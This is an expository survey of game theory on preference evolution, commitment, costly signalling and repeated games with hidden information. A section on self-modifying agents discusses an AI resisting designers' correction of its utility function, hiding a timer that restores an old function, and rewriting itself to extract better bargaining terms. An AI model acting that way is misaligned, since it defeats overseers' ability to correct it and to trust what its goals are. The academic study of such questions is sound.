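A human delegate may also have aims of his own that suit neither side. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* considers a seller who must use one contract both to motivate an intermediary to serve her and to strengthen her position against the buyer. Researchers studying delegation as commitment have mostly neglected how these two purposes interact.

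### Preferences that spread because they pay

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses which don't behave roughly as if they maximised profit are unlikely to survive. But if a manager who cares about sales can earn more profit than one who doesn't, competition might eliminate the managers who care only about profit. Economists have similarly asked whether natural selection or imitation, if it rewards material success, produces people who care only about their own material success.

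In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach to studying how preferences evolve. In this kind of model, people inherit or learn their preferences, meet in pairs and play an equilibrium of the game that their preferences define. Their material payoffs, such as food or money, then determine which preferences become more common. A preference is evolutionarily stable if any small group of newcomers with a different preference earns less on average than the existing population. Nobody in the model adopts a preference on purpose, and the model does not settle whether the evolved preference is a person's own.

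Alger and Weibull describe a model by Helmut Bester and Güth in which two people each choose how much effort to make. Suppose a person who makes effort x while her partner makes effort y gets a material payoff of x(1 − x + y/2), so each person's effort makes the other's more productive. Two selfish people each make an effort of 2/3 and get 0.444. If one of them instead adds a third of her partner's payoff to her own when she decides what to do, she makes an effort of 0.73, her selfish partner responds by raising his to 0.68, and she gets 0.446.

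The newcomer's partner gets 0.465 and gains more than she does. But altruism can still spread, because selfish people are so common that they nearly always meet one another, and then each gets 0.444. A weight of one-third on the partner's payoff is stable, and when everyone has it, everyone gets 0.469.

Applied to the two firms, where each firm's output makes the other's less profitable, the same method leads to spite, with a stable weight of minus one-third on the rival's profit. Spiteful firms each produce 3/16 and earn about 0.0234, compared with 0.0278 each for a pair of selfish firms. But a selfish newcomer could not take over, because spiteful rivals would reduce its profit to 0.0225.

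Alger and Weibull find this pattern in a wide class of games. Altruism evolves if one person's extra effort makes it worthwhile for the other to do more, and spite evolves if it makes it worthwhile to do less. They conjecture that populations which hunted big game in teams may therefore have become more altruistic than those that gathered roots and berries. This assumes that our ancestors could tell who was altruistic.

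Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, proved a more general result. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of the distortion gives her a higher material payoff. The market example shows why. If a firm declares a cost of 0.49 instead of 0.50, it produces slightly more than the most profitable amount, which lowers its profit by about 0.00004. But its rival then produces less, which raises the firm's profit by about 0.0006, 13 times as much. Declaring 0.51 would lower the firm's profit, because its rival would produce more. No distortion can help someone whose decision involves nobody else.

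### What others can see

Preferences can influence other people's behaviour only if those people can detect them. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) worked out how much detection matters. They allowed every possible utility function to compete, not just a single family, such as those that vary in altruism.

If people can observe one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give everyone more if they all used it. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 50 each, two defectors get 32 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 60 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. In a selfish population, everyone defects and gets 32. Newcomers who prefer mutual cooperation to getting 60 by defecting can defect against selfish people, so that both sides get 32, and cooperate with each other for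 50. They get more on average than the selfish people, so defection is not stable.

By the same argument, spite is stable only in models that leave out firms that are indifferent between all outcomes. Such a firm could produce 3/16 against a spiteful rival, as spiteful firms do, and 1/8 against another indifferent firm, in which case each would earn 0.031. Economists call this a secret handshake.

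If nobody can observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. People then treat newcomers like everyone else, so a selfish newcomer will outperform the population unless existing members already choose whatever earns the most against the population's current behaviour. Dekel and colleagues also show that every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing her strategy, is stable.

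Real people can observe one another's preferences only some of the time. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, Dekel and colleagues found that their results still hold when people almost always or almost never observe preferences, with one exception. An inefficient strict equilibrium can be stable if preferences are completely hidden, but may stop being stable if there is even a tiny chance that someone will observe them.

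Unselfish preferences can survive without being visible if people tend to meet others like themselves. Alger and Weibull consider someone who chooses as if, with probability κ, her partner would do the same as she does. When she chooses x and her partner chooses y, her utility is (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x), where π is the material payoff. Suppose κ is 1/2 and she faces a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting yields 60 against a cooperator and 32 against another defector. She cooperates, because cooperating is worth 50 to her and defecting is worth half of 60 plus half of 32, or 46.

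Siblings have a one in two chance of sharing some rare inherited traits. In a population where siblings cooperate, a rare defector therefore gets 60 half the time, when her sibling cooperates, and 32 half the time, when her sibling also defects. She averages 46, less than the 50 that cooperators get. Alger and Weibull prove more generally that if preferences are hidden, a κ equal to this tendency to meet one's own kind is stable against any preference that leads to different behaviour. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), where individuals choose their partners, selfish preferences and efficient ones can each fail to prevail.

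### Personas

People may also learn within their own lifetimes which preferences it benefits them to act on. In *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues call these preferences personas. In their model, each person has an underlying utility function and a small set of personas. She picks a persona, reveals it, perhaps through her mood or tone of voice, and then has to act on it. Everyone chooses the persona that leads to the best result by their underlying utility function, given how others will respond.

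Suppose two people in the prisoner's dilemma above can each be selfish or charitable, where a charitable person values both payoffs equally. If at least one is selfish, both defect and get 32 each. A charitable person paired with a selfish one defects too, because cooperating would give the pair an average of only 30. If both are charitable, they can cooperate and get 50 each, so each has a selfish reason to become charitable, even if they play only once. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium between two charitable people, because if each expects the other to defect, each prefers an average of 32 to an average of 30.

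Wolpert and colleagues use the model to explain why a fine can reduce cooperation. Suppose anyone who defects has to pay 6. Mutual defection now gives each person 26. If a charitable person cooperates with a defector, he gets 54 and she gets nothing, an average of 27. This is more than 26, so the fine leads her to cooperate even with a selfish person. He gets 54 by exploiting her and would get only 50 by being charitable, so both people choose to be selfish and end up with 26 each instead of 50.

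Increasing the gain from cooperation can also make it fail. If mutual defection gave each person 28 instead of 32, the benefit of cooperating would rise from 18 to 22. But a charitable person would then again let a selfish person exploit her, because that gives an average of 30, while mutual defection gives 28.

A persona doesn't have to be generous or even sensible. In another example from Wolpert and colleagues, a player whose dominant strategy leads to a payoff of 1 can get 5.5 by committing to choose at random, because her opponent then switches to a move that is better for her. They compare this to adults acting less clever than they are when they play with small children.

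### The mimic's advantage

A person could, however, display a charitable persona and then defect. If her partner believed her, she would get 60 instead of the 50 she would get by being sincere. If everyone could do this, nobody would trust the display, and each player would go back to defecting and get 32. Wolpert and colleagues accept that dishonest signals would have this effect, and note that the evolutionary models also assume honest signals.

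They answer that moods are hard to fake and slow to change. Most people have little control over the small movements of their faces, and actors may need years of training to be convincing. Some actors succeed by working themselves into the character's feelings, so the display is no longer false. Wolpert and colleagues also cite an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which people rejected low offers much more often when they had little time to decide. This fits the idea of a persona that people can drop only with time and effort, but it would also fit ordinary anger that fades, whether or not the anger brings any strategic advantage.

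The signals don't have to be perfect. Suppose people recognise a mimic with probability d and never wrongly suspect a sincere person. When they recognise a mimic, they defect and both get 32. A mimic then gets 32d + 60(1 − d) on average, which is less than 50 if d is above about 36 per cent. Heifetz and colleagues studied imperfect observation more formally in one example and found that some distortion of preferences nearly always survived, whether players could observe preferences only in some encounters, observed them with errors or had to give up some of their payoff to signal them. They could not extend this result to games in general, because many games have too many equilibria when preferences are partly hidden.

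A person can also defeat someone else's commitment by ignoring it. Suppose a firm always produces 1/6, whatever its rival does. A rival that declares a cost of 3/8 to its program then earns 0.024, less than the 0.028 it would earn by declaring its true cost. The first firm earns 0.017, less than before but more than the 0.016 it would earn by giving way.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, adds such fixed actions to Bester and Güth's model. Altruism and spite are then no longer the only preferences that can last, and no strategy is fully stable. The paper also penalises strategies for complexity. Working out the best response to each opponent takes more thought than always doing the same thing, and if it is penalised even slightly more, the only stable strategy in a single game is to always play the action from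 the selfish equilibrium.

But people play many different games, and a fixed action that works in one may be wrong in the next. Someone who relies on fixed actions has to learn one for each game, while someone with a general concern for others can apply it in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated small populations that played two games. The players came to share a single degree of altruism or spite, which depended on how often they played each game, but only when each extra rule carried a large penalty. In most of the simulations, the penalty for each rule was 100 or 200 times the penalty for the ability to work out a best response. They acknowledge that this might look unrealistic, but reply that a person develops that ability once and has to keep learning and recognising new situations.

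Complexity costs also make the secret handshake less of a threat. A newcomer who treats her own kind differently from everyone else needs a more complicated strategy than a fixed action or a consistent preference. Rare newcomers seldom meet one another, so the extra complexity puts them at a disadvantage in almost every encounter and helps them in very few. An inefficient population can therefore survive.

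A mimic would presumably need extra effort too, because she has to work out both what her pretended preferences would lead her to do and what she really wants. DiGiovanni and colleagues do not test this, since they assume that players know one another's preferences. They suggest that people could learn these preferences through repeated dealings, but accept that players often have reasons to send false signals. They also cite a model by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin in which the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences. The stable outcomes in that model depend on how much of a burden that ability is. A mimic who can deceive with little effort, and who expects to deal with each partner only once, has little reason to act on the preferences she displays.

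## Whether an adopted utility function can become the true one

The painting's buyer could hold out for 60 without sending a delegate. She could adopt a policy of bargaining as if the painting were worth only 60 to her. She could acquire, perhaps through years of practice, a disposition to refuse any higher price without weighing it up. Or she could change what she wants, so that the painting really is worth only 60 to her.

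Suppose the dealer makes a final offer of 80. If the 60 was only a policy, she drops it, buys the painting and gains 20. If she has the disposition, she refuses and misses a gain of 20, because she still values the painting at 100. If she has changed what she wants, she also refuses, but she misses nothing, since buying at 80 would now leave her 20 worse off.

### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known case for acquiring a disposition of this kind. His constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could do better by exploiting them. If people can judge one another's characters, they will cooperate only with those who have this disposition. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a constrained maximiser then gets 50, while an ordinary maximiser gets 32.

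Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to acquire the disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Critics such as Derek Parfit reject that step. For example, if the dealer never noticed the buyer's disposition, she loses 20 by refusing his final offer and gains nothing. This dispute is about which acts are rational, and neither side needs to assume that her utility function has changed. A constrained maximiser still ranks the 60 she could get by exploiting a cooperator above the 50 she gets by cooperating.

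Being disposed to cooperate differs from preferring to cooperate, though a behaviourist could equate them. The difference shows in how an agent feels about outcomes she does not choose. Suppose she cooperates, but a clerk mistakenly records her move as a defection, so she gets 60 and her partner gets nothing. She would be pleased if she were a constrained maximiser, but sorry if she had come to prefer mutual cooperation.

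### When an agent would rewrite itself

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that a machine able to edit its own utility function may have reason to do so, because other agents may respond to the function itself. If they responded only to its behaviour, the machine could keep its old function and behave as the new one would make it behave whenever that served the old one better. In the paper's example, a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions threatens to kill you and destroy everything you value unless you change yours. Pretending to have changed it would not work, because the scanner would detect the old function.

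*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would change its own utility function. In the paper's model, the agent repeatedly chooses both an action and the utility function that its next version will use. One example is a chess program that values winning and finds a bug in its interface that lets it switch to a function giving everything the maximum score of 1. Suppose the program would win 60 per cent of its future games if it kept its function, but only 10 per cent if it switched, because it would no longer have a reason to play well. Whether it switches depends on how it evaluates the future.

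| Type of agent | How it evaluates the switch | Keep | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the function it will have afterwards | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming that it will play as well as before | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its current function, allowing for how the switch would change its play | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent switches, the ignorant agent is indifferent and so may switch by accident, and the realistic agent keeps its function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and evaluates them by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means that the agent keeps doing as well as it can by its initial function, which may be a bad one. A realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in that function.

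An agent deciding whether to change its utility function can evaluate the change only with its present one. Miller and colleagues give the example of a machine that values paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks, which will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each leads to. They would say that we had misunderstood the hedonistic chess program's goal, which was always a high score rather than winning. Everitt and colleagues instead treat evaluation by the current function as a feature that designers have to build in.

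Their result does not rule out an agent rewriting itself to win a deal. It assumes that the agent's modifications do not affect what it observes next, which is false if a partner reads the agent's utility function and reacts to it. An agent that anticipates this reaction, and evaluates it by its current utility function, may then have good reason to change that function.

The result also requires perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it fails for agents that sometimes choose badly or have inaccurate beliefs about the world. Self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially, and they can gradually lose the right goals even if they started with them. An agent may therefore end up with a new utility function even though adopting it did nothing to advance the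 old one.

### An offer to change back

Suppose a program manages 40 acres of land, and its utility function, A, counts only acres of woodland. A neighbour who wants more meadow owns 60 acres of old woodland that he plans to fell. He offers to put those 60 acres in a permanent trust if the program first replaces A with function B, which counts only acres of meadow. He can read the program's code, so he will know whether it has. A promise to grow meadow would not persuade him, because once the trust existed, a program with function A would do best to break its promise.

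Suppose a program manages 40 acres of woodland and decides by function A, which counts acres of woodland. It is offered a deal in which a trust will maintain 60 acres of woodland elsewhere if the program replaces A with B, which counts acres of meadow. Under B, the program will turn its own 40 acres into meadow, but the deal still leaves 60 acres of woodland instead of 40, so the program rewrites itself. A year later, an engineer offers to restore A free of charge, which would not affect the trust. If the program accepted, it would replant its land, leaving 100 acres of woodland and no meadow. That outcome scores higher than the present state on A (100 to 60) but lower on B (0 to 40). The program now decides by B, so it refuses.

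There are at least three views about which function is the true one, and they have different implications.

| The true function is | If someone can restore A | If nobody can restore A |
|---|---|---|
| The present one, B | Restoring A would go against what the program wants. | The program has lost nothing that it wants. |
| The original one, A, because the change served it | Restoring A would serve the program, even if it resists. | The program will act against its true function for good. |
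| Whichever governs once the reason for the change has lapsed | The program's response to the offer shows which it is. | It is B, because nothing else can govern. |

The case for B is that it explains everything the program now does and would do, including in private. Nothing in the program still favours woodland, so from its present standpoint, restoring A would be no different from imposing a function it never had. But on this view, a function adopted as a bargaining device counts for as much as one the program had from the start.

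The case for A treats the program as a delegate of its earlier self, like the buyer's delegate who refuses 80 on her orders. Miller and colleagues describe a change that makes this view attractive. A machine that values paperclips expects to meet enemies, so it visibly rewrites itself to hate green ones. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips, as the original function required. If that function is still the true one, the enemies are helping the machine.

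However, the buyer still exists and still values the painting at 100, whereas the earlier program no longer exists. If nobody can restore A, whether A is the true function makes no difference to what the program does or would do. Even mentalists, who think preferences are real states of mind, expect a preference to play some part in motivating action. It seems more accurate to call A the true function of the earlier program and B the true function of the later one.

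If an agent has changed its utility function more than once, we cannot assume that its present function serves the original one. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. A powerful agent that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its function. Suppose war would leave 10 of each product, and giving in would lead to 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The allies now judge the second change by their shared function, on which giving in scores 30 and war scores 20, so they give in. By the paperclip maximiser's original function, this is the worst possible result.

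Miller and colleagues suggest that when the paperclip maximiser first changed its utility function, it should have protected itself by including in the new function a strong aversion to any later change that the original function would rank as a loss. The original would then remain as a constraint within the new one. The maximiser's ally would want similar protection for thumbtacks, since a fondness for them would be of little use if the next change could erase it.

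On this view, the true utility function is whichever one governs the program once its reason for adopting B has lapsed. The engineer's offer tests whether the program would then return to A. The neighbour can no longer withdraw the trust, so keeping B no longer serves A. If the program went back to planting trees, B would have been only a policy for pursuing A. The program refuses, so on this view B has become its true utility function.

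The result would be less clear if the program had hidden a timer that restores A after two years. Miller and colleagues expect agents to consider such tricks, and expect other agents to trust them less as a result. Until the timer runs out, the program sincerely favours meadow and would delete the timer if it found it. But A will eventually govern its choices, so a strict version of this view implies that A was the true function throughout. It seems odd to attribute a preference to a program that would do all it could to avoid acting on it. We can avoid this implication by asking what the program itself would choose once the reason lapsed, instead of what another process would make it choose.

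The reversal test works only if the offer carries no penalty and the agent knows this. A program that had only pretended to rewrite itself would also turn the engineer down if it suspected that he worked for the neighbour and that the trust was not really permanent. The courtier who hunted out of fear would face the test once the king had died and the spies had gone home, though he might then keep hunting only out of habit.

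### Bargaining with modified agents and successors

Even if B is now the program's true function, other people may have reasons to consider its history. Miller and colleagues point out that if two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that has visibly rewritten itself to hate getting less than $80 would probably get at least $80. The Nash bargaining solution could give it $90, just as it would have given Yusuf 0.9 of the unit if he could have claimed that any share below 0.8 was worse than no deal. A lie detector would not help the other agent, because the rewritten agent reports its preferences honestly.

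In a comment on Udell's *Abadarian Trades* (2022), an essay about how to respond to unfair offers, Tom Shlomi argues that we should bargain with a modified agent as if it still had its original utility function, and with a successor agent as if it had its creator's. Otherwise, anyone could get a better deal by building a more demanding successor.

Shlomi's version of the essay's rule is to accept an unfair offer just rarely enough that the other side would have done better by being fair. Suppose the agent originally valued only money, so that a fair split was $50 each, and it now demands $80. If the other agent accepts with a probability just below 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, the demand brings in slightly less than $50 on average, so by its original utility function the agent would have done better not to change. Removing the incentive leaves the other agent with about $12.50 on average, instead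 of the $20 it would get by always accepting.

One objection is that this ignores what the agent now wants. Someone who needs the land program's help and treats it as if it had function A will offer it trees. The program will refuse them, and both sides will miss a deal that a few acres of meadow would have secured. Giving the program worse terms may not deter anyone either, if it changed by accident or because somebody else tampered with it.

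The rule could also prevent changes that benefit everyone. The neighbour protected his woodland only because he believed that the program would really care about meadow. If he had insisted on treating it as if it still had A, there would have been no deal. Shlomi's argument is strongest when an agent changes to take a larger share from someone who never asked it to change. In such cases, a bargainer could use the agent's original function to decide how much to concede and its present one to decide what to offer.

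Either way, the bargainer has to know the agent's history. An agent that rewrote its utility function last week may behave exactly like one that has always had that function. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines AI systems that can read one another's full histories, including those of their predecessors. Shlomi expects existing bargaining theory to be enough in that case, as long as the agents try to bargain well. He regards uncertainty about how others have modified an agent's values as an important unsolved problem when such records aren't available.

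### Acting on a compromise

Agents may also adopt a function that combines their own values with other people's. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposes this for agents who can never meet. He builds on what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. In an example, twenty people who reason alike each choose, without communicating, between giving every other participant $2 and taking $5. Whatever the others do, each gets more by taking the $5. But if each can expect the others to choose as she does, she can expect to get $38 if she gives and $5 if she takes.

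Oesterheld argues that the universe probably contains many distant agents who reason as we do, and that if we promote their values where we are, they are more likely to promote ours where they are. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his paper, calls this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds in its *Overview* (2017). The argument relies on treating one's own choice as evidence about choices one cannot influence, which standard causal decision theory does not allow.

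Oesterheld argues that, to get the full benefit, all participants should act on the same compromise utility function. If the compromise satisfies expected utility theory, and ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every participant does, a theorem based on Harsanyi's work shows that it must be a weighted sum of the participants' own functions. Oesterheld would set the weights so that everyone gains equally compared with having no compromise, though he leaves open exactly how to measure the gains.

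One of his examples suggests that the participants keep their own utility functions even when they agree to maximise a shared one. Two agents will each be able to send themselves one unit of cake or send the other 1.2 units. The first values strawberry cake at 2 a unit and vanilla at 1, and the second has the opposite tastes. They do not yet know which flavour there will be. If both agree to maximise the sum of their utilities, whoever prefers the flavour gets all the cake, which is worth 4.4 to that agent. If the flavours are equally likely, each agent expects 2.2 with the agreement and 1.5 without it.

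Then they learn that the cake is vanilla. The compromise now requires the first agent to give everything away, although it could get 1 by keeping its unit. Oesterheld thinks the first agent should have committed itself in advance, but it would not need to if it had come to care about the other agent's cake for its own sake. Likewise, a participant who found that nobody else reasoned as she did would have no further reason to follow the compromise. Someone who believed in satisfying everyone's preferences as a moral principle would carry on, because she would not see it as a compromise.

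If everyone acts on the compromise, their behaviour no longer shows what each of them values. Suppose Xenia cares only about art and Yusuf only about knowledge, and both act to maximise the sum of their utility functions. They make the same choices in the same circumstances, as they would if each had always valued art and knowledge equally. An observer can work out the sum but not each person's own function. Yet the participants need the separate functions to set the weights in the compromise, since the weights depend on what each person would gain. If they had mistaken an art lover for a lover of knowledge, their behaviour would not reveal the error, because everyone would act on the wrong sum and appear to confirm it.

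Oesterheld avoids this circle by suggesting that we make educated guesses about distant agents from what people on Earth value and how biological and cultural evolution shape values. He would count every preference that guides an agent's actions. This has to mean the preferences that would guide her without the compromise, because otherwise the compromise would be one of its own inputs. He also thinks that participants can start before they know much, for example by supporting research on the question or promoting values that many agents probably share. He notes that people often help one another without being able to describe even their own values in detail.

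In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Lukas Gloor describes an ideal procedure that he tells readers not to attempt: list every participant's values, predict what each would do under a draft compromise, and adjust the weights until all gain equally. His practical substitute starts with value systems found on Earth and weights them by the number and influence of supporters who take MSR seriously. Surveys of moral intuitions, which could include people who reject MSR, help to correct for accidents of history. Participants can ask a value system's supporters what would benefit it.

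This makes the compromise depend on stated utility functions, and an art lover could get art more weight by exaggerating how much is at stake for her. Oesterheld's general answer is that cheaters gain nothing, because others who reason like them will cheat too. But Gloor doubts that people on Earth reason similarly enough for one person's choice to be evidence of another's. If they do not, Oesterheld's answer gives survey respondents no reason to be honest.

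Participants may also deceive themselves about which function they are following. Gloor warns that someone with popular values may decide that a crude calculation of the compromise is good enough, without noticing that crude calculations favour popular values. Such a person would sincerely claim to act on the compromise while acting on something closer to their own utility function.

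## Signalled utility: what actions reveal and what they hide

When the buyer walks away from the painting at a price of 80, her exit is better evidence of its value to her than her claim that it is worth 60. A buyer who values it at more than 80 can still say 60, but she loses a purchase she wants if she walks away.

The evidence is weaker the more likely the dealer is to call her back and ask for 65. A buyer who really values the painting at 100 would gain 35 at that price instead of 20, so she does better to walk away if she thinks the chance of a call is above 20/35, or about 57 per cent.

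### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when an action can reveal qualities that an observer cannot see. In its model, employers do not know how productive applicants are, but can see how much education they have. Even if education teaches nothing, it can separate good workers from bad if good workers need less money, time or effort to get it, whereas if everyone needed the same amount, everyone would make the same choice.

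The same reasoning applies to preferences. Suppose an animal shelter wants to employ people who love animals, and getting the job raises anyone's utility by 10. The shelter hires only people who have volunteered there for three months. Volunteering lowers an animal lover's utility by 4 and lowers the utility of someone who only claims to love animals by 12. The animal lover gains 6 overall and the pretender would lose 2, so only animal lovers volunteer. In general, a signal can separate the two groups if its benefit is greater than the utility sincere people lose by sending it and smaller than the utility pretenders would lose.

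Now suppose the shelter lets volunteers read during quiet shifts. The animal lover spends those shifts with the dogs anyway, so her cost is still 4, but the pretender's cost falls to 8. The pretender would now gain 2 by volunteering, so the shelter can no longer assume that every volunteer loves animals.

In a separating equilibrium, people of different types act differently, so an observer can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium everyone acts alike, and an observer learns nothing about their types from what they do. When a pretender loses 12 by volunteering, the shelter can have a separating equilibrium. When the loss is 8, the outcome depends on how many pretenders there are. Suppose the shelter rejects anyone who hasn't volunteered, and a volunteer's chance of getting the job equals the share of volunteers who love animals. If nine in ten applicants love animals and everyone volunteers,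 each has a 90 per cent chance of the job, which is worth 9. Even a pretender gains 1 after subtracting the loss of 8, so everyone volunteers and the equilibrium is pooling.

If only half the applicants love animals, the result lies between separation and pooling. If everyone volunteered, the chance of a job would be worth 5, less than the 8 a pretender gives up by volunteering, so pretenders would stop. In equilibrium, a quarter of the applicants who don't love animals volunteer. Four in five volunteers then love animals, so the chance of a job is worth 8, exactly what a pretender gives up. Seeing that someone volunteered makes the shelter more confident that she loves animals, but not certain.

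People with different preferences may also act alike when a signal could have distinguished them. If the shelter thinks volunteers are no fonder of animals than anyone else, it will ignore volunteering, nobody will volunteer to get a job, and the shelter will not find out that it was wrong. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) describes the equivalent case in Spence's model, in which employers don't expect educated workers to be more productive and pay everyone the average wage, so nobody has a reason to study.

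Separation can be wasteful too. In Spence's main example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. An amount of education y costs the first group y and the second y/2. If employers set an education standard and pay 2 to workers who meet it and 1 to everyone else, any standard between 1 and 2 separates the groups. At a standard of 1.5, the more productive workers earn 2 and spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them 1.25. If the groups are the same size, everyone would earn the average of 1.5 without signalling, so both groups are worse off with it. The more productive workers still have to study because employers would otherwise mistake them for the less productive ones. The lowest standard that still separates the groups wastes the least.

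An observer also has to know why a signal is easier for some people to send. If volunteering is easier mainly for people with free weekends, the shelter will select them. Spence adds that people need not think of themselves as signalling. Someone who volunteered for years before the shelter had any jobs to offer had no reason to pretend for the sake of a job, so her record is better evidence than that of someone who started after seeing the advertisement.

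### Revealing a preference a little at a time

A volunteer gives the shelter one signal, but someone who acts many times in front of the same observer can choose how quickly to reveal her preferences. In the 1960s the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this choice in a model that Renault (2008) sets out in detail in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

Chance selects one of two payoff tables, a or b. Xenia and Yusuf both know the probability p of table a, but only Xenia learns which table it is. They then play the game with that table repeatedly. In each round she chooses a row while he chooses a column, and both see the choices. He owes her the amount in the table, but does not learn the amount during play. Both care only about the long-run average payment. Since the table determines what Xenia wants, Yusuf is in effect trying to learn her utility function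 from her moves.

Three standard examples have very different solutions. In each, the tables are equally likely. The payoffs below are Xenia's, in the order of Yusuf's columns from left to right.

| Game and row | Payoffs under table a | Payoffs under table b |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Game 1, bottom | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Game 2, top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
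| Game 3, top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Game 3, bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

In game 1, Xenia should choose top under table a and bottom under table b. Yusuf learns the table from her first move, but cannot use it against her, because her row gives her 0, the highest payoff in the game, whatever he does.

Game 2 could describe a thief and a guard. Each night Xenia enters one of two warehouses, and Yusuf guards one of them. Only one warehouse contains anything she wants, and she gets 1 if she enters it while he is at the other. If she enters it every night, she gets 1/2 on average the first night, since he can only guess where she will go. After that he guards the right warehouse and she gets nothing. If she tosses a coin every night, regardless of which warehouse she wants, he never learns which one it is. She enters the right warehouse half the time and finds it unguarded on half of those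 nights, so she averages 1/4 for as long as the game lasts, which is the best she can do.

In game 3, Xenia averages nothing if her moves fully reveal the table or if they reveal nothing about it. If Yusuf knew the table was a, he would choose the middle column and pay nothing, and under b he would do the same with the left column. If he learns nothing from her moves, he can choose the right-hand column, where the payoffs of 2 and −2 cancel out. Her best strategy is to choose a row at random once, with odds that depend on the table, and play it in every round. She picks top with probability 3/4 under table a and 1/4 under table b. If Yusuf sees top, his belief that the table is a rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the top row is worth 3, 1 or 1 to her on average, depending on his column. If he sees bottom, his belief falls to 1/4, and the bottom row is worth 1, 3 or 1. She therefore averages at least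 1 per round whichever row she plays.

### The Aumann–Maschler theorem

The general solution starts from what Xenia can get by revealing nothing. If she plays as though she did not know the table, the game is equivalent to one with a single table of average payoffs, with a weighted by p and b by 1 − p. Playing this way, she can guarantee an average payoff of u(p), the value of that game, and Yusuf can keep her from getting more.

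Xenia can also change what Yusuf believes by letting her moves depend on the table, as in game 3. If his belief starts at 1/2 and he knows her strategy, his possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average 1/2, so she cannot mislead him on average. But she can produce any set of beliefs that meets this condition, and then play without revealing anything more. Her payoff is then the average of u at those beliefs, with the same weights.

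The highest average she can reach in this way is the concavification of u, written cav u. This is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Its graph has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u from one end to the other. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the repeated game is cav u(p). In the long run, Xenia can guarantee herself that much per round, and Yusuf can keep her from getting more.

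| | u(p) | Reveal nothing | Reveal everything | Best, cav u at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | −p(1 − p) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Game 2 | p(1 − p) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Game 3 | Peaks of 1 at 1/4 and 3/4, with 0 at 0, 1/2 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In game 1 the graph of u sags, so the string runs straight between the two ends, where Yusuf knows the table. In game 2 the graph is an arch and the string lies along it, so Xenia gains nothing by revealing information. In game 3 the string runs from one peak to the other, above the dip at 1/2.

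The proof that Xenia cannot do better relies on a limit to how much Yusuf's belief can change. The squares of the changes add up to at most p(1 − p) on average, which is 1/4 if he starts at 1/2. If she moved his belief by 0.1 every round, she would reach that limit after 25 rounds. So in almost every round of a long game, his belief hardly changes. In those rounds she must be playing nearly as she would under the other table, and he can hold her to about u at his current belief.

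Renault calls this the dilemma of the informed player, who cannot use information without revealing it. The courtier who hunted every day of his life is an extreme case. He hid his love of books completely, but only by never spending a day in the library. By contrast, an agent that often gets what it wants against a capable opponent has to behave differently from agents that want other things, and an observer can learn about its preferences from the difference.

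Yusuf doesn't need to learn the table to protect himself. In game 2, he can count the nights on which Xenia has entered each warehouse while it was unguarded. If the count for one warehouse is above a quarter of all nights so far, he guards that one. If both counts are, he chooses at random, favouring the warehouse with the higher count, and if neither is, he tosses a coin. If she enters the same warehouse every night, he ends up guarding it about three nights in four. This rule holds her to 1/4 in the long run, whichever warehouse she wants. A player can therefore limit an opponent's gains without understanding her.

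The theorem is also a limited guide to real behaviour. Xenia's gain is always Yusuf's loss, but most people who watch one another, such as buyers and sellers, can both gain from a deal. The players are also perfectly patient. If Xenia cared only about the first night in game 2, she would go straight to the warehouse she wanted, and her move would reveal everything.

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends part of the theorem to other goals that depend only on what happens in the long run, such as keeping one's results steady. The informed player can still guarantee cav u, and needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But the other player may no longer have a single strategy that holds her to that amount whatever she does. The result does not cover players who value later payoffs less than earlier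 ones.

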